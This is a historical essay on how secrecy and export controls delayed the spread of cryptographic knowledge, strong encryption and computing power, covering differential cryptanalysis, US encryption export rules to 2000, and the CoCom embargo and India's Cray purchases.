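By late 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford had worked out several of the S-boxes' design criteria by studying the published tables. But for another twelve years nobody published an attack that explained those criteria.

The method became public through work on FEAL, a cipher weaker than DES but similar in structure, which the Japanese telephone company NTT had designed to run fast on small processors. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke FEAL's first version, which had four rounds, by comparing the encryptions of related messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir in Israel began work on the method the same year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on DES reduced to eight rounds without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on four-round FEAL that needed only 20 chosen messages.

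Biham and Shamir presented their general version in August 1990. It beat trying every key for up to 15 rounds of DES, but not for the full 16. Gilmore (1990) pointed this out in *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"* and concluded that the designers had known about this kind of attack. According to Marc (1993), in *Biham and Shamir on cracking DES*, the improved attack on all 16 rounds came in a paper dated 19 December 1991. Coppersmith then told Biham and Shamir that his team had known about the attack since 1974, though he would not say whether it was the strongest they knew of. He published the design criteria in May 1994.

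The lag from 1974 was 14 years to den Boer's attack and 16 years to the general method of differential cryptanalysis. The IBM criteria stayed secret for 20 years.

Differential cryptanalysis seems to have stayed secret mainly because very few people outside military and intelligence organisations studied cryptography in the 1970s. If Konheim is right, a small team at IBM found the attack within a few years while designing a cipher. Schneier concludes from this history, in *The Legacy of DES*, that the NSA was then two decades ahead of the state of the art. That probably overstates the agency's lead, since there was hardly any civilian field to compare it with.

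### Suspicion and weak ciphers

IBM could not offer the best argument for trusting DES, that it resisted an attack nobody else knew. At the 1976 workshop, participants questioned whether a public standard should have classified design criteria. One of them had found structure in the S-boxes that caused no weakness he could identify, but resembled what might hide a "trap door", a secret flaw that lets its maker read messages. The designer replied that there was no trap door and that analysts had found no shortcut in 17 person-years of work. Most participants accepted that IBM had chosen the tables to strengthen the cipher, but the allegations continued. The Senate committee investigated and concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but George was still answering the charge 33 years later.

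The suspicion also attracted the people who would end the secrecy. Schneier writes that the first academic cryptographers began by trying to break DES, or at least to understand what the NSA had changed. George said the agency itself "benefitted greatly" from seeing outsiders' work on the cipher.

Designers who did not know about differential cryptanalysis built ciphers that could not withstand it. NTT's designers had described their cipher FEAL as better than DES in several respects. After den Boer broke the four-round version, they doubled the rounds to eight, but Biham and Shamir broke that version with about 128 chosen messages. The designers then let users choose the number of rounds, but differential cryptanalysis was still faster than trying every key for any number up to 31.

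Differential cryptanalysis also worked against American designs, breaking the 16-round version of Ralph Merkle's cipher Khafre with about 1,500 chosen messages and an hour on a personal computer. Xerox had adopted Merkle's Snefru, a hash function, as its secure standard. A hash function condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and Biham and Shamir could find two messages with the same fingerprint in Snefru's two-pass version within three minutes. Once the attack was public, designers took account of it. Landau notes that it often determined the operations and the number of rounds in the finalists to replace DES.

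Secrecy may also have left DES weaker. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui found another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs about 2^43 messages that the attacker knows but need not choose. Coppersmith conceded that a stricter version of one criterion would have made DES more resistant to it, and that as far as he remembered, the stricter version was not on the list. Outside reviewers might have suggested it if they had seen the list, though nobody had published the attack before Matsui.

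### The advantage in codebreaking

The claimed benefit was that the United States could break foreign ciphers with a technique other countries lacked. The results on FEAL and Khafre show that the technique was powerful against ciphers whose designers had not prepared for it. Rival states built ciphers of the same family, and a history by the cryptographer Courtois and others describes four from East Germany, including a variant of DES.

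No public evidence shows that the NSA ever read a message with differential cryptanalysis. The document most likely to settle the matter is the agency's internal history of its mathematical codebreaking up to 1987, which the NSA has released only with heavy redactions, as Schneier (2025) noted in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"*. Such use is also doubtful because the technique normally requires chosen messages, and an agency that intercepts foreign traffic can seldom choose what the other side encrypts. Biham and Shamir's attack on eight-round FEAL can work without chosen messages, but it then needs about 2^36 blocks (some 550 gigabytes) whose contents the attacker already knows. The advantage may have been real, but the main evidence for it is Coppersmith's statement of why the technique was kept secret.

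### The delay to open research

The secrecy was mainly meant to keep the attack from rival intelligence agencies. No public record shows when any of them learned of it, so the delay to them could be anywhere from zero to the full lag. The delay to civilian researchers is easier to estimate. IBM could have published its reasons for the design along with the standard in January 1977, and a mathematician who read them could have begun attacking other ciphers within months.

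In the low estimate, outsiders take three years to turn IBM's explanation into working attacks, roughly as long as Biham and Shamir took from starting work to their attack on full DES. Outsiders would then have had the method in 1980, eight years before den Boer.

| Differential cryptanalysis | |
|---|---|
| First holder had it | By 1974 (IBM; the NSA possibly earlier) |
| A second party had it | 1988 in part (den Boer); 1990 in full (Murphy, Biham and Shamir) |
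| Widely available | From 1990 as a published method |
| Delay to open research, low | 8 years, if outsiders had needed until 1980 to develop it and den Boer's attack ended the secret |
| Delay to open research, central | 13 years, if IBM had published in 1977 and readers had used the method within months |
| Delay to open research, high | 16 years, if outsiders could have had the method in 1974 |

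## United States controls on civilian cryptography, 1977–2000

IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret after talks with the NSA. The university researchers who took up cryptography in the 1970s had made no such agreement and wanted to publish. The US government first tried to control their papers, with very little success. It had more success limiting the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. Those limits helped keep strong encryption out of most ordinary software long after its methods had been published.

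### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium with more papers from Stanford. He pointed out that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting weapons, also covered encryption. On this reading, printing a paper that foreigners could buy was an arms export, and its authors could face prosecution. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

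Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. Corrigan-Gibbs found that Hellman had already tried to avoid trouble with the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to stay out of. Schwartz thought publishing was legal, but said that if a court disagreed, Stanford could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers, since the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. On 10 October 1977 Hellman gave the talks at Cornell University while the two students stood on stage with him.

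The government took no action after Meyer's letter, which frightened people but did not delay any papers. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written it on his own initiative.

Its legal argument was also weaker than it looked. In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that ITAR was unconstitutional where it stopped private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The department thought that a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it came with precise guidelines and proper safeguards. The affected researchers did not learn of the opinion for almost two years, until a congressional subcommittee made it public. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that even the academics then negotiating with the NSA had not received a copy (*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, 1980). Admiral Bobby Inman,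 who became the NSA's director the same month Meyer wrote his letter, disagreed with the opinion.

### Two secrecy orders

The government had stronger legal authority when an inventor applied for a patent. A 1951 law, which extended wartime practice into peacetime, required the Patent Office to impose a secrecy order whenever a defence agency asked for one.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. About six months later Davida received a secrecy order. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the principles of the device to anyone but federal agents. The Patent Office did not tell him why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. A Seattle group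 led by Carl Nicolai received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler it planned to sell. Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle group's that October.

Inman called the first order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers at the NSA had requested it, although the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the Seattle order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security". The agency then required a board of senior staff to approve any new order. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

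These orders applied only to people who sought a patent, so they could not stop a researcher from publishing an idea without applying for one. Inman remarked that if Davida had published in a journal instead, there would have been no question of an order.

### The dispute over grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, was another possible point of control. In April 1977 two NSA officials told NSF staff that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF had already looked for such a directive and found none that covered research. It agreed only to let the NSA comment on grant proposals.

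Reading grant proposals was a poor way to spot dangerous results. The NSA had approved an earlier NSF grant to Ron Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest could hardly have been more specific, because he had not yet made the discovery.

In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to new proposals from Rivest and Leonard Adleman. He wrote that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and invited both men to discuss funding with the NSA instead. Adleman refused because he worried that the agency might classify his work and cut off his funding if he resisted.

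The NSF funded him that December, on condition that he report any result that might need classification and hold it back for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT, which already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, objected to the same terms for Rivest. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after negotiating milder wording. The NSA also started its own unclassified grants programme.

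### Voluntary review of papers

Inman would have preferred a law like the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it. Congress was unwilling to pass one, and the NSA's history describes the proposal as "dead on arrival", so Inman turned to negotiation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

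The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. It instead proposed a trial of voluntary prepublication review. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors who took part could still ignore the outcome.

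Davida, a member of the group, cast the only dissenting vote. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and thought two of them sensitive. In both cases it reached a settlement that satisfied the authors. Wallerstein notes that conditions were very favourable, because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject as well as anyone.

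The NSA's greatest worry was still that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through. The worry was reasonable, because voluntary review is weakest for such papers. A researcher who makes a breakthrough has the most to gain from publishing quickly. And since journals received manuscripts at the same time as the NSA, several outsiders might already have read the paper by the time the agency objected.

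By 1989 Merkle, then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption in software that also discussed the design of S-boxes, a subject on which IBM was still keeping silent. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Xerox executives said the NSA had reviewed the paper and asked them not to publish it, while an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of any review. Merkle had already given copies to colleagues for comment. One of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, a San Francisco computer consultant, who sent it over a network to more than 8,000 sites worldwide. Merkle told those sites that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done, but nobody could recall the paper. Gilmore had broken no criminal law, and Xerox decided not to sue.

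The NSA told Markoff that it approved about 93% of the papers it received. Accounts differ on how long the review scheme lasted, but on either account it held back very little. Inman later recalled that it fell apart after about ten years, while the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research.

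### Encryption as a munition

Products were easier to control than papers. The State Department licensed exports of weapons and other items on the Munitions List, while the Commerce Department licensed exports of dual-use goods such as vehicles and copying machines. Until 1983, every cryptographic product needed an individual export licence from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's advice.

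Export licensing rules made encryption hard to sell abroad. The exporter had to name the final customer, whom a company selling through dealers might not know. Approval had no deadline and could take months. The State Department could also refuse a licence without considering whether the customer would buy the same thing from someone else. These rules mattered little to American industry in 1979, when it exported only $1.8 million worth of cryptographic devices, nearly all for encrypting speech.

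As computers spread, the government made exceptions. Banks could buy strong encryption for moving money, and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get a licence. The most important exception was a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security, which Diffie and Landau (2005) describe in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Mass-market programs could be exported with little trouble if they used approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. Any public-key cryptography they used to exchange those keys was limited to 512 bits.

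Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, and a 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has 2^16 (65,536) times as many. A search that takes one second for a 40-bit key takes about 18 hours for a 56-bit key.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) reports that 40-bit keys gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered the key that protected a test order sent to Netscape's online shop. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

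The study committee found no technical analysis supporting the 40-bit limit and supposed that it was a political compromise. The limit didn't fully suit the NSA either. Bulk interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, and even a weak cipher hides their contents for that long. Diffie and Landau argue that 40-bit encryption on just a few per cent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable obstacle. The agency therefore had a reason to want less encryption in use, as well as weaker encryption.

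### How export rules reached American users

Americans could legally buy and use encryption of any strength at home, but most still got the weaker export version. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and selling a separate domestic version added marketing and support costs. It also made clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys that was sold in American shops and one limited to 40-bit keys that people, including those abroad, could download from the internet. Far more Americans used the weaker version because downloading was so much easier. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the National Research Council expected that many never would.

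The rules also affected software whose main purpose was not secrecy. Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, included a small amount of code that could encrypt messages. To be safe, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities, although the government had not meant to restrict software for checking identities. The State Department and the NSA even claimed control over programs that contained no cryptography but had an interface through which customers could add it.

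### PGP and Bernstein

Export control worked much better on large companies with products to sell and reputations to protect than it did on individuals. At about the time of the 40-bit deal, the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for over a year, then dropped the case without explanation.

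Diffie and Landau suspect that MIT Press's publication of PGP's source code as a book played a part in this. The code was printed in a typeface that made it easy to scan back into a working program. The government never challenged the book. It maintained that it could control code in electronic form but did not claim that it could censor the same code in print.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government, claiming a free-speech right to publish his encryption code electronically without a licence. He won in a federal district court in 1996 and in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the panel met, the government issued new export rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Bernstein's victory on appeal therefore set no binding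 precedent, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the controls were constitutional.

### The retreat, 1993–2000

The government spent most of the 1990s trying to allow strong encryption while keeping its own access. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper system for telephones, which had 80-bit keys but left copies of them with federal agencies. Few people bought it. In late 1996 the government offered to let companies export DES for two years if they promised to develop products with a similar way to recover keys. In September 1998 it allowed 56-bit exports more generally, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

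On 16 September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would loosen the controls itself, as a bill to do so was on its way to the floor of the House of Representatives. The new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. In June the European Union removed controls on exports among its members and close partners, and in July the United States largely did the same for exports to those countries.

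The government kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists keeping the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries among the policy's aims. Some American controls were still in place almost two decades later, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019).

Diffie and Landau attribute the reversal mainly to the internet, which created a huge demand for encryption and made it almost impossible to keep software inside a country. Open-source software weakened the controls further, because programmers abroad could add encryption to an operating system exported without it. The armed forces also wanted to buy cheap commercial software, but companies would not build good security into it while they could not sell it abroad.

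### Whether the controls slowed adoption

The National Research Council, whose committee included 13 members with security clearances, identified delaying the spread of encryption as one of the two main purposes of the controls. Supporters never claimed that the controls could stop it. Senior intelligence officials accepted that eavesdropping would become harder in the long run, but each year in which most foreign traffic stayed readable was valuable. By that standard, supporters could point to success in 1996, when few businesses abroad used encryption and much of the traffic that American agencies intercepted was in plain text.

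The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of cryptography. American companies made over half of the world's information-technology sales, and hardly any foreign company offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. People could download free encryption programs, but separate programs were inconvenient to use, and large companies seldom relied on software that no established firm supported.

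But encryption was also rare in the United States, where it was legal. This suggests that many people did not care about it, which fits Inman's recollection that strong encryption was available but there was no demand for it. The comparison is imperfect because the export rules also weakened the software that Americans used. The committee concluded that indifference and export controls probably both helped keep encryption rare.

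The controls also missed some of the most important targets, because major powers built their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice. Any delay mainly affected ordinary users, smaller companies and poorer states.

By the end of the decade, foreign companies were supplying encryption that export controls kept American companies from selling abroad. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, helped pay for the survey, which did not measure how many people used the products. Quality was uneven.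 When the National Research Council's committee read manuals from an earlier stage of the same survey, it found products that accepted keys of a single character, and one that used FEAL, the Japanese cipher that Biham and Shamir had broken. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

Hoffman and colleagues cite the German company Brokat, which barely existed in 1994. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European market. Customers who badly needed strong encryption could therefore get it, and American firms lost the business.

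Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judge that the controls succeeded for 40 of their 50 years. That probably gives the policy too much credit, because for much of that time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. The effect of the controls is clearest in the 1990s, when companies had strong encryption ready but shipped weak encryption instead.

### The cost in 2015

Many servers still supported weak ciphers after 2000, when the rules that had produced them were no longer in force. Web browsers and servers begin a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher, and in the 1990s programmers had added export-grade options so that American software could connect to its weaker foreign versions. *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that few people worried about these options because modern browsers did not request them and experts believed that almost no servers still offered them.

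On 3 March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK that proved this confidence wrong. An attacker between a browser and a server, for example on a shared network, changes the browser's request for normal RSA encryption to a request for export-grade RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit public key. The browser should reject a key it did not ask for, but several widely used programs had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker then factors the 512-bit number, obtains the private key and can read or alter the traffic.

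Factoring such a number had become cheap. The discoverers' report, *FREAK*, puts the cost at $70 to $100 and the time at 7 to 11 hours on rented computers. Many servers used the same temporary key for days, so an attacker could factor one key and then intercept many connections. The researchers factored keys from several sites, including the NSA's. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

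*The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) also found the flaw during a live election, in a server connected with the Australian state's online voting system. Voting had begun less than two weeks after the disclosure of FREAK. The server changed its key about every hour, which was too often for the researchers to factor it with the simple methods they had available.

A second flaw, Logjam, emerged the same year and affected the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. The attacker again tricks the two sides into using 512-bit numbers. Nearly all the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the modulus, which many servers share. After spending a week on one common modulus, Adrian, Halderman and colleagues needed only about a minute to break any exchange that used it. They found that 82% of vulnerable servers used the same modulus, and that 8.4% of the million most popular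 websites were open to attack. The original 2015 version of their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, put the share of websites at 7%.

Export policy was only partly to blame. FREAK also depended on a programming error, and server operators had had 15 years to switch off the old ciphers. But without the export limits, attackers would have had no 512-bit option to exploit.

Inman later saw the balance differently. When Corrigan-Gibbs asked him in 2014 whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could produce systems to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He was thinking of the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter.

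### The delay from each instrument

Controls on papers barely delayed the spread of knowledge. The Stanford papers appeared on schedule, and the NSA asked for few changes during the years of voluntary review. The longest delay was about a year, from the Seattle group's patent application in 1977 to the end of its secrecy order. These figures can't include research that people avoided for fear of trouble, though the National Research Council saw little sign of a lasting effect.

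Export controls delayed mass use of strong encryption by years. Netscape was selling a 128-bit browser in American shops by early 1996 but could not freely export encryption of that strength until January 2000. The delay could have been longer than those four years, because the controls also discouraged companies from building strong encryption for Americans. The high estimate therefore starts from the 40-bit deal of 1992. The low estimate allows for weak demand and for foreign suppliers like Brokat.

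| | Control of papers: academic cryptography | Control of exports: strong encryption in mass-market software |
|---|---|---|
| First holder had it | 1977 (Stanford, for the papers in the Meyer dispute) | By early 1996 (American buyers of Netscape's shop version) |
| A second party had it | October 1977 (the symposium audience) | January 2000 (foreign buyers, by legal export) |
| Widely available | On publication | From 2000 |
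| Delay, low | 0 years, if authors published when they would have anyway | 1 year, if weak demand and foreign suppliers made most of the controls irrelevant |
| Delay, central | 0 years, allowing a few weeks for review | 4 years, if companies would have shipped the strong version everywhere from 1996 |
| Delay, high | 1 year, if officials had held a paper as long as the Seattle scrambler | 8 years, if companies would have built in strong encryption from 1992 |

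## The embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc, India and China, 1949–2016

Computers were a better target for export control than encryption software. One leaked copy of a program could supply everybody, but every computer user needed a machine, and few companies could build the fastest ones. From 1949 the United States and its allies tried to keep the better machines from communist countries. The United States later refused certain supercomputers to India and Intel processors to China. The Soviet bloc, India and China all built substitutes, with very different results.

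### How CoCom rated computers

The allies worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which lasted until March 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in a 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes it as an informal body that coordinated the members' own national controls. By the 1970s, European manufacturers were looking for customers in the East. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* says Washington kept Britain's cooperation by letting it sell slower machines there while strictly controlling faster ones.

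Officials therefore needed a way to measure speed. In the mid-1980s they used a "processing data rate", based on how many bits a processor could handle per second. A mainframe rated above 48 million had almost no chance of approval for the Soviet bloc. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* reports that the US Defense Department treated this figure as a "red line", while Commerce officials called it an informal trigger for closer scrutiny.

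In 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure of computing power, composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). For a single processor, the formula multiplies operations per second by (1/3 + w/96), where w is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds. A processor that performs 300 million 32-bit operations per second rates 200 Mtops, just above the 195 Mtops threshold for a supercomputer that the United States and Japan agreed on in 1991.

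The limits soon fell behind the market. The two governments raised theirs to 1,500 Mtops in early 1994, but *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) estimated that machines below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops could not be controlled effectively because so many were made and so many dealers sold them. Washington had already stopped trying to control some personal computers in January 1985.

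### Copying the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers in which programs written for a small model also ran on larger ones, so customers could upgrade without rewriting their software. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 of them. The Soviet Union's attempt at a compatible family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and probably sold fewer than 1,000 machines, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979).

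The Soviet government and its allies decided to copy IBM's design instead. They called the result the Unified System, also known as ES EVM (from its Russian initials) or Ryad ("row"). The date of the decision is uncertain. The official history puts it in December 1969, when six countries signed an agreement. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan to that journal about ten years earlier, and a Soviet minister's deputy described the project publicly in December 1967.

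The first ES machines went into production in 1972, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), but Goodman found that the factory in Minsk took back the first small batch for redesign within two months. Only three of the six models shown in Moscow in May 1973 were in production at the time.

The designers could copy IBM's instruction set, the list of basic commands a program can use, and so use software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars. Western governments had no practical way to withhold the software because IBM had thousands of customers, bloc countries had legally bought several System/360 machines, and Soviet owners could join SHARE, the IBM users' group whose members exchanged programs. An East German ES-1040 ran one of IBM's operating systems unchanged.

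The bloc also obtained IBM computers illegally, but the CIA judged that public and proprietary IBM documents had helped the designers more than studying the hardware had.

### What the manuals could not supply

Copying IBM's computers was difficult wherever the design depended on how IBM made its parts. IBM's machines carried out each instruction through a sequence of smaller steps, called microcode, which was timed to suit IBM's circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so the microcode was practically useless on them. The makers of the ES-1020 seem to have tried it anyway, which may explain why their first machines failed. Adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them.

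The chips were even harder to copy. Soviet engineers began with circuit diagrams identical to those of a popular Texas Instruments series. American factories added gold to precise spots on each chip to make it switch faster. Soviet factories apparently could not do this reliably, so the engineers added an extra transistor to each circuit to get similar speeds.

Published literature could also mislead Soviet designers. The ES-1050's designers used circuit boards with 12 layers, probably because Western articles had praised multilayer boards. American engineers seldom used more than four layers for the same job because they had learned that many boards with more layers came out faulty. The Soviet designers may not have known that Western engineers had become less enthusiastic about multilayer boards.

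Even complete, legal access to a technology could achieve little. In the 1970s, a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a finished plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, with documentation detailed enough to build duplicates. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in the year it handed over the plant.

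Owners of the finished computers got little help keeping them running. Goodman reports that a repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. At one institute in Uzbekistan, an ES-1020 stood for three years in a room without air conditioning and ran three hours a day, when the norm was fifteen.

### The size of the gap

CIA analysts compared when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. By 1985 they found the Soviet Union behind in every field.

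| | Soviet lag behind the United States, 1985 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers (16-bit) | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| High-performance disk drives | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

Comparing dates of first delivery understates the Soviet lag, because one working machine counts as much as a thousand. When the analysts accounted for quantity, quality and cost, their estimate of the lag in mainframes grew by about four years. Soviet officials hoped to be building 1,000 of their main minicomputers a year by 1982. By then, nearly 100,000 of the American machines on which the most popular Soviet versions were modelled were in use worldwide.

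The gap was growing. In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s, and expected that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s.

### How much of the gap the embargo caused

Most of the evidence points to causes of the lag inside the Soviet Union. The CIA's 1985 assessment lists nine reasons for it, and the embargo is not among them. Factories had to meet production quotas, so they neglected quality. Managers gained little by taking risks on new products. Design institutes and factories coordinated so badly that engineers sometimes had to redesign a computer to suit the plant that would make it. Soviet secrecy also did damage, because officials divided up information so strictly, especially where it had military uses, that teams unknowingly repeated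 one another's work.

Soviet leaders had also chosen to fall behind in some respects. Goodman argues that until the 1960s they saw computers mainly as calculating machines for scientists and engineers. The armed forces could have had better transistorised computers before 1964 if they had pressed for them, because the secrets of the transistor had spread quickly through the West.

The decision to copy IBM limited how far the bloc could catch up, because it had to wait for IBM's designs. But copying alone need not have put it seven years behind. The American company RCA was selling computers based on the System/360 design by late 1965, and Goodman considers the Japanese the most successful copiers. The Japanese had good component factories and customers who could buy from other suppliers. The CIA reported in another paper that the Soviet programme was at one point "at least three years behind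 schedule", and blamed a shortage of integrated circuits and severe assembly problems.

The embargo probably contributed to that shortage. The 1985 assessment predicted that a complete factory or detailed production know-how from abroad would narrow a particular gap, at least temporarily, and noted that the Soviet Union was urgently seeking the know-how to make disk drives. The experience in Yerevan suggests that such help would have been less useful than it appeared.

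The case for the embargo is much stronger for supercomputers. A laboratory that buys a finished supercomputer can start using it within months, whatever the state of the country's chip factories. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart call the controls on the fastest machines "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases of a hostile country secretly obtaining and using one. The US Commerce Department, which ran many of these controls, paid for their study. The most powerful Soviet computer in series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could perform 94 million calculations per second (94 megaflops), while the American Cray-1 had a peak of 160 megaflops in 1976.

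ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". That is fair for supercomputers, but less so for ordinary mainframes, which the Soviet Union would have had trouble making and maintaining in large numbers even if it had been free to buy anything.

### India's two attempts to buy a Cray

India got a Cray supercomputer from the United States, though a smaller one than it wanted. In October 1987, Washington agreed to sell the single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million after turning down a request for the two-processor X-MP/24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month, a minister told the Indian parliament that the two models used identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). People still often describe the case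 as a simple refusal. *Supercomputing in India*, from the government's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), says that the United States denied the sale of a supercomputer for weather forecasting.

The conditions of the sale mattered more than the missing processor, because they allowed only the weather service to use the machine. From the US government's point of view, these safeguards worked. In 1992 Indian newspapers reported that guards had turned away engineers who wanted to use the machine for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles.

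India then ordered a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. According to a March 1993 *Washington Post* report by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Cray built the $10 million machine in about 1990, but for two years American officials could not agree on how to keep it from being used to design nuclear weapons. India withdrew in December 1992. The computer stood in Cray's Wisconsin factory, stripped of its outer panels, and staff used its insides to test spare parts. Nobody else wanted it because its technology was by then 11 years old.

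Meanwhile, India had launched a national programme in 1987 to build its own supercomputers. UNIDO, the United Nations industrial development agency, cites delays in getting the Cray as a major motive, along with confidence in Indian engineers. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work. The machine used many cheap processors working in parallel instead of a few very fast ones. These were transputers, British chips designed to be linked together, which India could import freely.

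Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM cost $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy. Such comparisons generally use theoretical peak speeds, which assume that every processor is always busy. According to Wikipedia, the largest PARAM 8000 had a peak of 1,000 megaflops but sustained only 100 to 200. Programmers had to divide each problem among up to 256 processors, and many scientific programs written for a Cray did not divide easily. In 1995 C-DAC still had more than a hundred people working on software, and much of that work was adapting existing programs.

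### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

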